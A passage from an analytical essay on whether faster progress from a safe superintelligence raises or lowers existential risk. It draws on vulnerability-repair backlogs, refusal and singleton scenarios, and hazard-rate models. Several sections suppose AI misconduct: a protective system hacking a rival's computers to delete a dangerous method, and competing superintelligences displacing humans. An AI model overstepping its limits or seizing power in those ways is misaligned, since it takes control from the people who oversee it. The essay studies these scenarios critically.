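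By late May, Anthropic reported that the model had found an estimated 23,019 flaws in these projects, including 6,202 it rated serious. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real, but confirmed only 1,094 of them as serious.

Repairs went much more slowly. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 (6 percent) that maintainers had fixed, according to a company notice quoted on the security site Openwall (2026). Maintainers had fixed 75 (14 percent) of the roughly 530 reported flaws that Anthropic considered serious, so they were apparently dealing with the worst ones first.

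VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted again about five months into the project. By then maintainers had fixed 202 flaws and had received reports of another 2,096 that were not confirmed as fixed. VulnCheck emphasises that only 0.8 percent of all findings had led to a repair, but that figure understates the defenders' performance because it includes more than 20,000 findings that nobody had yet reported to a maintainer.

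In the roughly three and a half months between the two counts, maintainers fixed about 105 more flaws, while the number of reported flaws without a known fix rose by about 600, from 1,499 to 2,096. If repairs continued at that rate and no new reports came in, clearing the unfixed flaws would take nearly six years. This is a measured example of the backlog that grows when dangers arrive faster than society absorbs them.

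The six-year figure is probably too high. Anthropic counts only the repairs it knows about, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and minor flaws may not be worth fixing. The data also come from the company that makes the model. In the post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few flaws had been fixed and suspected that something was wrong with the data. He considered Anthropic's refusal to release the details a big problem.

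Still, the accounts agree that the delay comes after flaws are found. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports Anthropic's view that checking, reporting and patching have become the new bottleneck. The model had greatly increased the number of flaws found, but there were no more people to fix them. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

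Far fewer than half of the reported flaws were known to have been repaired, so the situation resembles the last column of the table, where more searching by both sides helps attackers. This holds only if attackers search as well as Anthropic does, and the counts don't cover attacks. If attackers had nothing as good as Mythos Preview, defenders gained a head start but were making repairs slowly.

A safe superintelligence would probably repair flaws much faster. The earlier Linux example, in which AI systems found weaknesses and drafted repairs, suggests that people need not remain the ones who write patches. Maintainers would then have to decide whether to trust patches they had no time to read. Safety is also clearly undersupplied in open-source software, because thousands of companies depend on the code and each can leave the others to pay for its maintenance. Better AI would lower the cost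 of maintenance but would not settle which companies pay for it.

### Why software may flatter defence

Even a slow software fix is quick by the standards of other fields. Once developers have a patch, they can send it to millions of machines overnight at almost no cost. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected, and some people will refuse it. Developers can also try a patch on a copy of the system and withdraw it if something breaks, neither of which is possible when vaccinating a population.

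A software company also owns the code it is protecting, so it can search for flaws and fix them before release. Once a flaw is gone from every copy, attackers can no longer use it. People can't rewrite the human immune system this way. A vaccine protects against particular pathogens, and an attacker may be able to design one that evades it.

Biology slows attackers down too, but it probably slows defenders more. Defenders have to wait for trials and reach billions of people, while an attacker can skip trials and needs to infect only a few people if the disease is contagious. If defenders fall behind in software, they are unlikely to keep up in biology with the same tools.

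Judging defence by software can also make it look weaker than it is in other fields. Anyone with a computer can attack from another country, often without being caught, and old machines may never receive an update. Defenders can guard the rare materials that some weapons require, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, but software attacks require no such materials.

### What can wait for a superintelligence

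If a safe superintelligence will be much better at building defences, people might reasonably leave the work to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a company that searches for drugs by hand today gains only the few years before that happens. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which will probably come late, although they would like a few people to become experts in it.

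They give several reasons why other problems can't wait. One is that some problems will arrive before a system that could solve them. For example, AI may become good at misleading the public before anyone can use it to govern AI that does this.

In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem does. The norms countries are now setting for autonomous weapons may affect how large a drone army anyone builds later. The last major agreement on outer space has stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years, so a precedent set shortly before superintelligence arrives might still be in force long afterwards.

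Delays that no adviser can remove have a similar effect. Treaties take years to negotiate. When the system arrives, voters and company boards will already have chosen most of the people in office, and those people will start with whatever they know about the subject.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, a condition MacAskill and Moorhouse call a veil of ignorance. A country with a 20 percent chance of controlling everything might trade that chance for a guaranteed 20 percent share, but it would no longer have this reason to share once it had won.

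Some of the preparation for an engineered pandemic can wait for superintelligence. Designing a vaccine against a particular pathogen can mostly be left until then, and much of today's laboratory work towards one may prove unnecessary. But the pathogen might come first, since an attacker may need only an AI system well short of superintelligence. Physical defences also take years to make and install. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention stockpiles of protective equipment, systems for tracking new pathogens, and far-UVC lamps, which disinfect indoor air with a kind of ultraviolet light. These work against many diseases, including natural ones, so the money isn't wasted if the attack never comes. A superintelligence might design a better lamp a year later, but the lamps already installed would help people in the meantime.

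Very little of the work to prevent a small group from using AI to seize control of a government can wait. The group doesn't need a superintelligence, because its members are willing to help and may already have considerable power. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI. If the group succeeds, it will also control later, more capable systems, and an obedient superintelligence would then defend the new rulers. Nearly everyone might support limits on such power today, but people will oppose those limits more strongly once they know that they stand to gain the power.

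Acting early is difficult in this case, though, because a promise to share power is useful only if the winner can't break it, and the technology that would make such promises binding may depend on advanced AI. Rivals could stop being willing to agree before they are able to commit themselves. Ordinary measures, such as dividing control of computing power among several countries or requiring more than one person's approval for military orders, are less elegant, but people can start on them now.

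### Attempts to change the ratio

Differential technological development means trying to develop protective technologies before the dangers they protect against. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom advocated speeding up research on vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and slowing work on biological weapons as much as possible. He was pessimistic about bans on anything with large commercial potential. Nielsen thinks he was too dismissive of such bans, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar.

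Bostrom also put superintelligence on the list of technologies to speed up. He argued, for example, that it would shorten the period between the first dangerous self-replicating nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Nielsen replies that this is "not obvious at all", because superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. They disagree about the fourth premise, and neither settles it. Nielsen has nevertheless come to think it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop protective technology in time.

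Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme called "d/acc" in 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" mainly for defence and decentralisation. He wants people to put more effort into technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software, and he prefers those that don't need a powerful authority to run them. This preference separates him from Bostrom, who in 2002 included surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk. It also rules out some defences that might work, since watching for new pathogens or illegal weapons is easier with a central authority.

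Nielsen uses the word "coceleration" for speeding up both safety and capabilities. He uses "safety" very broadly, to include institutions, and is especially concerned with the kinds of safety that companies have no short-term reason to supply. At present, better AI systems create a market and regulators try to catch up. He finds it interesting to imagine the reverse, with progress in governance determining how fast the market develops.

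One tool he considers is a tax on AI systems in proportion to the danger they create. Setting the rate would be extremely hard. Three successive American administrations put the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50, less than $10 and over $200, even though scientists had studied that harm for decades. A superintelligence sold for designing medicines might pose a much greater danger that no one had noticed.

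All three programmes require somebody to tell protective research from dangerous research in advance. Nielsen collects cases where informed people disagree about which is which. A missile shield defends a country, but it could also let that country strike first without fearing retaliation. A vaccine could protect the public, or the army that releases the disease. Geoengineering might limit global warming or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Brain implants could help people keep up with AI, or give a company influence over what they think.

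Technologies that already exist are easier to classify. Nobody seriously disputes that flame-retardant building materials make people safer. But the idea was meant to guide decisions about technologies that don't exist yet, whose effects will depend on who owns them and what else has been invented. Nielsen recommends that funders get independent opinions from varied sources and repeat the assessment regularly. That would catch some mistakes, though perhaps only after a discovery had spread.

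A reassessment might also change what funders pay for within a single field. Searching for software flaws counts as protective research if developers repair them before attackers find them, but may be dangerous otherwise. More than 2,000 reported flaws are waiting to be repaired, so paying maintainers to fix them would probably protect more people than paying for another search.

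## Whether a safe superintelligence would hold back dangerous inventions

The argument's fifth premise is that neither a safe superintelligence nor its owners would keep dangerous inventions in the laboratory. If they did, defenders would have less to do. The premise is more plausible for a system that obeys every user than for one that refuses dangerous requests or protects the world. Its plausibility also depends on how many other superintelligences exist.

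### A cheaper way to separate isotopes

Suppose a company that makes materials for hospital scanners asks a superintelligence for a cheaper way to separate isotopes. Isotopes are forms of a chemical element that differ slightly in weight, and the company needs particular ones for its products. It has no interest in building a bomb. The system finds a cheaper method and recognizes that, with some changes, the same method would also enrich uranium in a building the size of a garage.

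An obedient system hands over the method. It may mention the uranium, but the company decides what happens next. The company could keep the method secret or patent it, which means publishing it. It earns money from cheap isotopes and would suffer almost none of the harm if more countries or groups got nuclear weapons, so it has little financial reason to hold back. With an obedient system, the fifth premise is therefore a claim about people, whose record is mixed. The biologists working on mirror life stopped, but the makers of leaded petrol carried on for decades.

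A system that refuses dangerous requests has to decide when to do so. If it waits until someone mentions uranium, the company gets its machine, and an outsider may work out how to adapt it to uranium. If it refuses as soon as it sees where the research leads, patients lose a useful product, and people could infer from the refusal that there is something to find. The system could instead look for a design that works only on light elements, or run a guarded plant that sells the isotopes without revealing how it makes them. Either would give patients most of the benefit, but the company could still take its original question to a rival's system.

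A protective system would also prepare for somebody else to find the method. It could tell nuclear inspectors what to look for, design a cheap detector and recommend tighter control of uranium ore. Governments could ignore this advice. If they did, the system might consider breaking into a rival's computers to delete the method, which would be governing people instead of advising them. Its makers would have to decide in advance how far it may go, and they might well disagree.

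### Why somebody else may say yes

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany was no longer trying to build an atomic bomb. Nielsen writes that Rotblat was the only physicist to leave for that reason, and that he knew his leaving would not change whether the Allies built or used the bomb. If a superintelligence turned the isotope company away, its refusal could likewise make no difference to whether the invention was made or used.

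Nielsen thinks refusal is unstable because people disagree about where the limits should be. Elon Musk has called for a "TruthGPT" that tries to understand the nature of the universe. Armed forces are unlikely to accept a system that withholds useful facts from them, and many open-source developers and idealists value the search for truth too highly to accept a cautious company's limits. Some companies will have respectable reasons to want the knowledge that a cautious system withholds.

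He also thinks it is easier to build a system that understands reality than one that also withholds dangerous knowledge. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a simple goal, and developers can check progress against reality itself. To make the system withhold knowledge, they must add a list of things too dangerous to reveal, which depends on shifting social agreement. Developers can also reuse the techniques behind a restrained system to build a less restrained one, and people can remove the safeguards from openly released models.

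A system that holds back dangerous inventions could lose many of its customers to a competitor that is only slightly more useful, if Bostrom (2019) is right about how little it takes to tempt people. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their yearly income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He finds it plausible that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt half of them.

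Nielsen makes this point by comparison with matches. A match that could not set fire to curtains would protect a town only until somebody struck an ordinary one. In his view, a system can be safe only relative to a particular environment. He expects superintelligence, like fire, to require massive changes to the world, and if some recipes for ruin exist, he thinks there may be few or no environments in which a superintelligence is safe.

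A safe superintelligence's refusal to help could still stop careless and half-hearted people, even if determined people went elsewhere. Safety matches similarly prevent some accidents by lighting only on a prepared surface, although they do not stop arsonists.

Nielsen has good reason to expect less restricted systems, but they also have to be capable enough to matter. If the closest unrestricted rival is two years behind, refusing the isotope company delays the enrichment method by about two years. That delay is long enough if inspectors can install their detectors in one year, but not if they need five. The lead may also be hard to keep if the cost of AI tasks falls as fast as Genewein and colleagues calculated.

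The number of developers matters too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides for everyone because any one of them can go ahead alone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects will never produce a superintelligence, but a few successful ones would be enough to create this problem. The table shows the chance that at least one developer drops its restrictions, if each decides independently.

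| Developers able to build the system | If each has a 1 percent chance | If each has a 5 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 72 | 52% | 98% |

The individual chances are invented, and real developers don't decide independently. A law or a scandal could make them all more careful at once, and a race could make them all more careless. Rendall and colleagues fear that even responsible developers would cut corners if they worried about a rival gaining a decisive advantage. They doubt that the United States and China are already in such a race, but they worry that talk of one could start it. China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, and the American government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips.

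### A system that says "not yet"

A reader of Nielsen's 2025 essay suggests a different kind of refusal. Developers could align a superintelligence to the principle that it should not develop technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. The reader points out that people have sometimes seen dangers early, as with the nuclear chain reaction and mirror life, and that a superintelligence should be able to do at least as well.

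In the isotope case, the system would tell the company to wait and would release the method once inspectors had working detectors. This is better than a list of forbidden topics because it deals directly with the gap between discoveries and defences. It is also harder, because the system has to predict how quickly parliaments, inspectors and courts will respond as well as what a machine can do. If it is too pessimistic, patients wait unnecessarily. Explaining the delay may reveal the secret, but nobody can check the system's judgement without an explanation.

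The rule also restrains only the systems that have it. Bostrom argues more generally that one careful developer achieves little if many careless ones get the same technology soon afterwards, unless something else has made the world stable in the meantime.

### If there is only one superintelligence

The danger from less restricted rivals would disappear if one system became a singleton, able to stop anybody from building another. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, raised this possibility in response to the 2025 essay. What happens to dangerous inventions would then depend on that system's goals. In this scenario, Byrnes wrote, "alignment is the goal", contrary to the essay's title.

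Nielsen replies that he does consider alignment a goal, but a subsidiary one that companies are likely to keep pursuing without further encouragement because it makes their products better. He also thinks the focus on alignment has probably brought a singleton closer in time but made it less likely to happen at all, though he admits the issue is very complicated.

This reply does not refute Byrnes's conditional claim. If there is going to be a singleton, almost nothing matters more than its alignment, however many people already work on it. Nielsen's answer is about where the next researcher should go, which is a separate question. So they disagree largely about how likely a singleton is.

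There are reasons to doubt that a single dominant agent would emerge. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) questions whether one agent could determine the whole future, or even keep its aims coherent within a limited sphere. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, so the leader could not simply disarm its rivals. But a superintelligence might find a way that none of these people have thought of, so their doubts alone are weak evidence.

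Getting to a singleton could also be dangerous. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States race ahead, use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate a worldwide safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States had won, that an American government might not make safety a priority, and that a monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

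Whether a singleton would hold back dangerous inventions also depends on whose wishes it follows. Some readers of Nielsen's essay argue that imperfect defences only delay the danger, whereas an aligned superintelligence could be a lasting solution because it would be more reliable than any human institution. Another reader replies that a system aligned with humanity as a whole would have to displace existing institutions, which would resist, so a system aligned with one state or company is more likely.

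As a compromise, the makers could instruct the system to preserve existing institutions and to intervene only against existential catastrophes. Or a few countries could develop it while the United Nations sent observers and had a say in the design. Countries that agree on very little else have all joined the Montreal Protocol, so the sceptical reader seems to go too far in thinking that any such project would first require a world government and agreement on moral philosophy. But countries would give up far more by accepting a machine that could overrule them than they did by giving up CFCs.

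### If there are many

If there are many superintelligences, no single owner decides everything. But one pessimistic argument is that such a world would still end badly for ordinary people, even after a fairly gentle transition with imperfect safeguards.

The argument starts from the generous assumptions that AI systems mostly do what people want, defence is easier than attack at first, property rights survive and everyone agrees to leave the Earth to humans. Even so, some systems will be keener than others to acquire resources. These systems will end up with more, and they will make more copies and successors like themselves. For a while this hurts nobody, because most of the solar system is unused. Once it has all been claimed, systems that still spend resources on humans fall behind those that don't. The systems that get ahead could push humans aside without hating them, much as colonial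 powers often pushed indigenous peoples aside simply because they were in the way.

On this view, ordinary humans would die out, or have to change themselves beyond recognition, perhaps 10 to 80 years after the transition. Those figures are a guess, and the argument is meant to support only moderate confidence. Rendall and colleagues say states face a similar pressure, since those that don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. They say this could lead to catastrophe even if the states' AI is aligned, and that an aligned system may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

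Competition would also weaken restraint about inventions. A system that withholds a profitable method falls behind one that uses it, just as the isotope company loses customers to a less scrupulous rival. To prevent this, the systems that still care about people would have to agree on a permanent safeguard while they are in the majority. The safeguard would need the power to stop any runaway competitor and the judgment to allow harmless change. It would also have to come early, because superintelligences might live through hundreds or thousands of years of their own history in one calendar year.

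One objection is that superintelligences should be good at making deals. A struggle that destroys shared resources leaves everyone worse off, and very intelligent systems could probably find a way to avoid it. But competition might remove any concern they had for humans before they learned to cooperate this well.

Other critics doubt that anyone can plan such a safeguard. Somebody who watched the first steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet, and a detailed plan for the next three centuries would probably have made things worse. These critics think that giving up power permanently is at least as dangerous as dealing with problems as they arise, because people who have given up power can't enforce the bargain they made.

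It is also possible that every superintelligence would stay under human control. Competition would then favour the most ruthless owners, who might attack first. Preventing this would take an enforceable agreement not to use superintelligence to build weapons in secret. This scenario would resemble today's world of rival powers more than paradise or extinction.

History is somewhat encouraging, because people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers as their destructive power grew. Nielsen suggests that people in 5000 BCE would probably have predicted ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. But he thinks it would be foolish to assume that institutions will improve fast enough this time.

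The pessimistic argument is strongest as a warning against relying on good intentions. If the first systems are kind but nothing keeps their successors kind, competition can erode much of that kindness. The argument is much weaker as a forecast, because it depends on many generations of rivalry without an effective agreement, and nobody knows whether superintelligences would allow that.

### The price of a brake

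If refusing to develop a dangerous invention fails because someone else agrees to develop it, the obvious remedy is to stop everyone else. Bostrom thinks this would take extremely reliable preventive policing within countries and strong global governance between them, both of which are missing from his semi-anarchic default condition.

He considers milder measures and finds them insufficient. Censorship can't stop someone from rediscovering an idea. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere. Deterrence does nothing against people who don't mind being caught. Even halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might reduce the danger from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether it would take one person or thousands using such a weapon to cause devastation, and halving helps only in the narrow range of cases where it leaves too few people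 to do so.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extreme policing could look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. AI monitors the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts human officers, who can ask questions or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output, and savings on ordinary crime might more than cover it.

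The social harm would be much greater. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If about 8,000 people cannot be deterred, this policy would imprison 800,000 innocent people. To keep the number that low, the alarm could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, eight million innocent people would be imprisoned.

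A superintelligence could make fewer mistakes, and it could often monitor less than people's entire lives. In the isotope case, inspectors could concentrate on uranium and a few machines. They could not do this if the dangerous ingredients were glass, metal and batteries.

Policing at home also doesn't stop governments from attacking one another. Bostrom suspects that stronger control over citizens may make wars worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on states that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations effectively. For dangers that come from states, he suggests a global institution that could ban a weapon and carry out inspections, or keep its own arsenal as a precaution. It might also have to force reluctant countries to monitor their citizens, even where constitutions protect privacy.

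Bostrom does not recommend either capacity outright. Better surveillance could protect a despotic regime from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good, since no other country would be left as an example of a better alternative. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns of the downsides of relying too much on governance.

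Nielsen finds it interesting that the United States has never had a military coup, despite the enormous power of its Department of Defense. Part of the reason may be that a coup needs many soldiers to cooperate, and they can refuse. This protection would disappear if an obedient superintelligence ran the cameras and drones. A superintelligence that could refuse orders might preserve it, but only if the rulers could not change what it refuses.

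Waiting for a clear emergency is risky too. Bostrom notes that a global treaty can take decades and a surveillance system many years, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react. One option is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but any later government could then switch it on.

Nielsen is looking for a way to watch for dangers without having to trust the people watching. Surveillance is already important to fire, aviation and nuclear safety. He wants technology or the laws of nature to enforce limits on surveillance, so that those limits don't depend on officials behaving well. One of his examples is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting them. A company that makes DNA to order could use it to screen orders for dangerous sequences while keeping customers' designs private. Another example is a physical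 form of zero-knowledge proof, which could let inspectors confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning how it works.

He says surveillance of this kind isn't possible with current understanding, although he considers many of the ideas promising. A superintelligence could help develop them. Even with encryption, somebody would have to decide what the system searches for. A government could extend the search from dangerous sequences to banned books, and even perfect encryption wouldn't hide the people reading them. Limits on what the system may search for would therefore need protection as strong as the limits on access to the data.

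### When the fifth premise fails

The premise fails completely if someone keeps each dangerous invention away from the people who would misuse it until there is a defence against it. This could happen in several ways:

- A refusing system recognises the danger, and its unrestricted rivals need longer to catch up than defenders need to prepare.
- Every developer capable of building a superintelligence accepts similar limits, and each can check that the others are keeping to them.
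- A singleton judges dangers well and wants to hold them back.
- The owners of an obedient system choose to hold back, and nobody else can do the work.

The second arrangement becomes harder to maintain as AI gets cheaper. Rendall and colleagues think that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement among a few large companies or countries would then no longer be enough.

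Holding back only some of the dangerous inventions can still prevent a backlog. If *a* dangerous capabilities would otherwise arrive per decade and society can absorb *b*, the share that must be held back to keep the backlog from growing is 1 − *b*/*a*. In the earlier example, acceleration raised arrivals to 30 and absorption to 13.5, so the required share is 55 percent. If arrivals rose to 100 and absorption stayed at 13.5, it would be 86.5 percent. A system that refused every explicit request for a weapon but helped every gene therapist and isotope company might hold back far less than the required share.

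These shares apply to inventions that stay out of reach, and a delay is less effective. If rivals rediscover everything two years after the leading system refuses it, dangerous capabilities still arrive at a rate of 30 per decade after the first two years. The backlog then grows as fast as it would have without the refusals, but starting two years later, unless defenders use the extra time, which requires knowing roughly what is coming. A system that refuses silently leaves them no better informed, while a protective one could give inspectors the design for the detector on the day it refused the isotope company.

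## When faster progress raises total risk and when it lowers it

Some dangerous inventions will probably get past every kind of restraint. If a safe superintelligence brings them sooner, the world becomes more dangerous for a while, but it may also develop defences against them sooner. Finding out which effect is larger requires adding up the risk over the whole future, and a few economists have built models that do this.

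### Risk per year and risk for good

The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Cumulative risk, *X*, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The chance of lasting survival is

survival = e^(−*X*)

where e is about 2.718. For example, a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year for a century adds 0.1 to *X*. If there were no other risk, the chance of survival would be e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent.

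If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1 percent forever, *X* would grow without limit and the chance of lasting survival would be zero. If it started at 0.1 percent and fell by 1 percent a year, *X* would never exceed about 0.1, and the chance of lasting survival would again be about 90 percent. So civilization has a chance of lasting only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep *X* finite.

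A state risk lasts as long as a given technological condition does. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since war could break out in any year that they exist. A transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology. For example, physicists feared that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, and that risk would have been the same if they had run the same test ten years later.

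### Crossing dangerous ground faster

If state risk is the only risk, faster progress can improve the chance of lasting survival even if every new technology is at first more dangerous than the last. Suppose technology passes through three stages of 50 years each, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 percent a year, and the danger then ends. Cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.225, so survival is about 80 percent. At twice the speed, each stage lasts 25 years, cumulative risk halves and survival rises to 89 percent. People enter the worst stage 25 years sooner but are out of it 50 years sooner.

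The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also proposed the American race to superintelligence, prove this in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let the hazard rate depend only on the level of technology, *A*. Write *h*(*A*) for the hazard rate at that level and *v*(*A*) for the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. Technology takes d*A*/*v*(*A*) of time to advance by a small step d*A*, so

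*X* = ∫ *h*(*A*) d*t* = ∫ *h*(*A*)/*v*(*A*) d*A*

The first integral sums the risk over years, and the second sums it over levels of technology. If technology moves faster through some range of levels, *v* is larger there, so that range contributes less risk, while the other levels contribute as much as before.

If the hazard rate never falls fast enough, *X* is infinite, and the chance of lasting survival is zero with or without a temporary acceleration. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make *X* finite. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology. Then *X* is infinite if technology rises by the same amount each year, but finite if it rises by the same percentage each year.

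Stopping technology permanently is the worst choice in this model, because it keeps the hazard rate at its present level. Going back would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

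The proof covers only what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a sector-neutral acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up by the same factor. If weapons came twice as fast, vaccines, treaties and inspections would have to as well. A safe superintelligence probably wouldn't speed everything up equally, since it could speed up software far more than clinical trials or elections.

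### Safety as a luxury

The proof also gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has raised it until now, people would be accelerating on the "blind hope" that the trend reverses. Their second mechanism is meant to supply a reason. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety.

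In their model, technology sets the most that people could consume, and a planner decides what share of this, *x*, they actually consume. The rest goes to safety, either as spending or as profitable activities that the planner forbids. The hazard rate is

*h* = *c* × *A*^α × *x*^β

Here *c* is a constant, α is how strongly technology raises the hazard rate, and β is how strongly sacrifices lower it. Their simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. If people instead keep their old standard of living and put all the gains into safety, *x* halves, which divides the hazard rate by four. Since the doubled technology also doubles the hazard rate, it falls by half overall.

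How much a planner wants to sacrifice for safety depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, doubling consumption makes one more dollar worth about a third as much as before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that lasting survival is possible under the planner's best policy only if γ is greater than 1, which many economic estimates suggest it is. The hazard rate then follows an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the economists' curve in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer. The hazard rate climbs at first, while people are too poor to want to pay for safety, and declines later as they pay more and more.

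The planner doesn't have to care much about distant generations. In the simulation, which starts in 1949, the planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year and technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard rate reaches 0.1 percent about now, peaks about 25 years from now, and eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year. The chance of lasting survival from today is about 65 percent. These figures are not a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters to give roughly this hazard rate today and this date for the peak.

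They then let technology jump ten years ahead. The probability of lasting survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points, because civilization skips ten years of risk. But the risk over the following ten years also rises, from about 1.1 to 1.3 percent, because those years are now closer to the peak. In conference slides with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today could therefore accept the model and still want slower progress.

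Growth can also be too slow for survival. With the simulation's values, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time, or safety improves too slowly for *X* to stay finite. At exactly the fifth power, growth would be 5 percent a year after a century and 0.5 percent a year after a thousand years.

Some evidence supports the first half of this mechanism. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the data as consistent with the prediction that societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth. The second half, that money can buy enough safety, is an assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result requires β to be greater than α. Otherwise, even putting all the gains from new technology into safety would not lower the hazard rate, and catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell towards zero. The assumption seems reasonable for pandemics,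 since money can buy sensors, vaccines and clean air, and all of them work. It is much less obvious that money could buy enough safety against a cheap recipe for ruin.

### When safety keeps its own timetable

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. Suppose technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where *t* is the number of years from now, and safety improves on a schedule that technology can't hurry. The hazard rate is then

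*h* = *c* × (1 + *t*)^*k* × (1 + *t*)^(−2)

A higher *k* means faster technological progress. Cumulative risk is *c*/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1 and infinite if *k* is 1 or more. The table uses a starting hazard rate, *c*, of 5 percent a year, which is far higher than most estimates but makes the differences easy to see.

| *k* | Hazard rate after 100 years | Chance of surviving the first century | Chance of lasting survival |
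|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 91% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.03% | 83% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 40% | 0 |

Even in the last row, the hazard rate falls every year, but not fast enough. After a century it is a tenth of its starting value, and people might reasonably think the worst was over.

This is the dispute about lagging institutions in mathematical form. Acceleration should help if laws, treaties and defences speed up along with technology, and hurt if institutions keep their current pace. If technology and institutions both move twice as fast from *k* = 0.5, cumulative risk halves and survival rises from 90 to 95 percent.

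Many cases fall between these positions. Suppose technology runs at twice its old speed, again with *k* = 0.5, and safety doesn't speed up at all. Survival falls only from 90 to 88 percent, and speeding up safety by about 20 percent is enough to bring it back to 90. With *k* = 0.9, safety needs to speed up by about 37 percent. So total risk doesn't have to rise even if the argument's fourth premise is true and defences speed up less than threats.

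The required speed-up is this small because the formula makes the hazard rate much more sensitive to safety than to technology. Nobody knows whether this is true of the real world. The counterexample is also more extreme than a simple doubling, because raising *k* makes technology's lead over safety grow forever.

To make the backlog of unabsorbed capabilities more concrete, suppose 30 dangerous capabilities lie ahead. Each adds 0.1 percent a year to the hazard rate from the day it arrives until society absorbs it, and society absorbs them one at a time in order of arrival. In a slow world they arrive evenly over a century, and in a fast world all 30 arrive in a decade. A capability-year is one capability left unabsorbed for one year.

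| Arrival of the 30 capabilities | Society absorbs, per decade | Capability-years of exposure | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a century | 3 | 100 | 90% |
| Over a decade | 4.5 | 888 | 41% |
| Over a decade | 19 | 100 | 90% |
| Over a decade | 30 | 10 | 99% |

If arrivals come ten times as fast, absorption has to become a little more than six times as fast to keep the risk the same. If absorption also becomes ten times as fast, nearly all the risk disappears. If it becomes only one and a half times as fast, the chance of survival falls by more than half.

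Slow institutions cause the extra risk here only because they get overloaded. If society could work on all 30 capabilities at once and each took three and a third years, the exposure would be 100 capability-years no matter how fast the capabilities arrived. Faster progress would then leave the total risk unchanged, as long as the unabsorbed dangers didn't make one another worse. The unrepaired flaws in open-source software suggest that real defenders do have backlogs.

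### What a year of waiting buys

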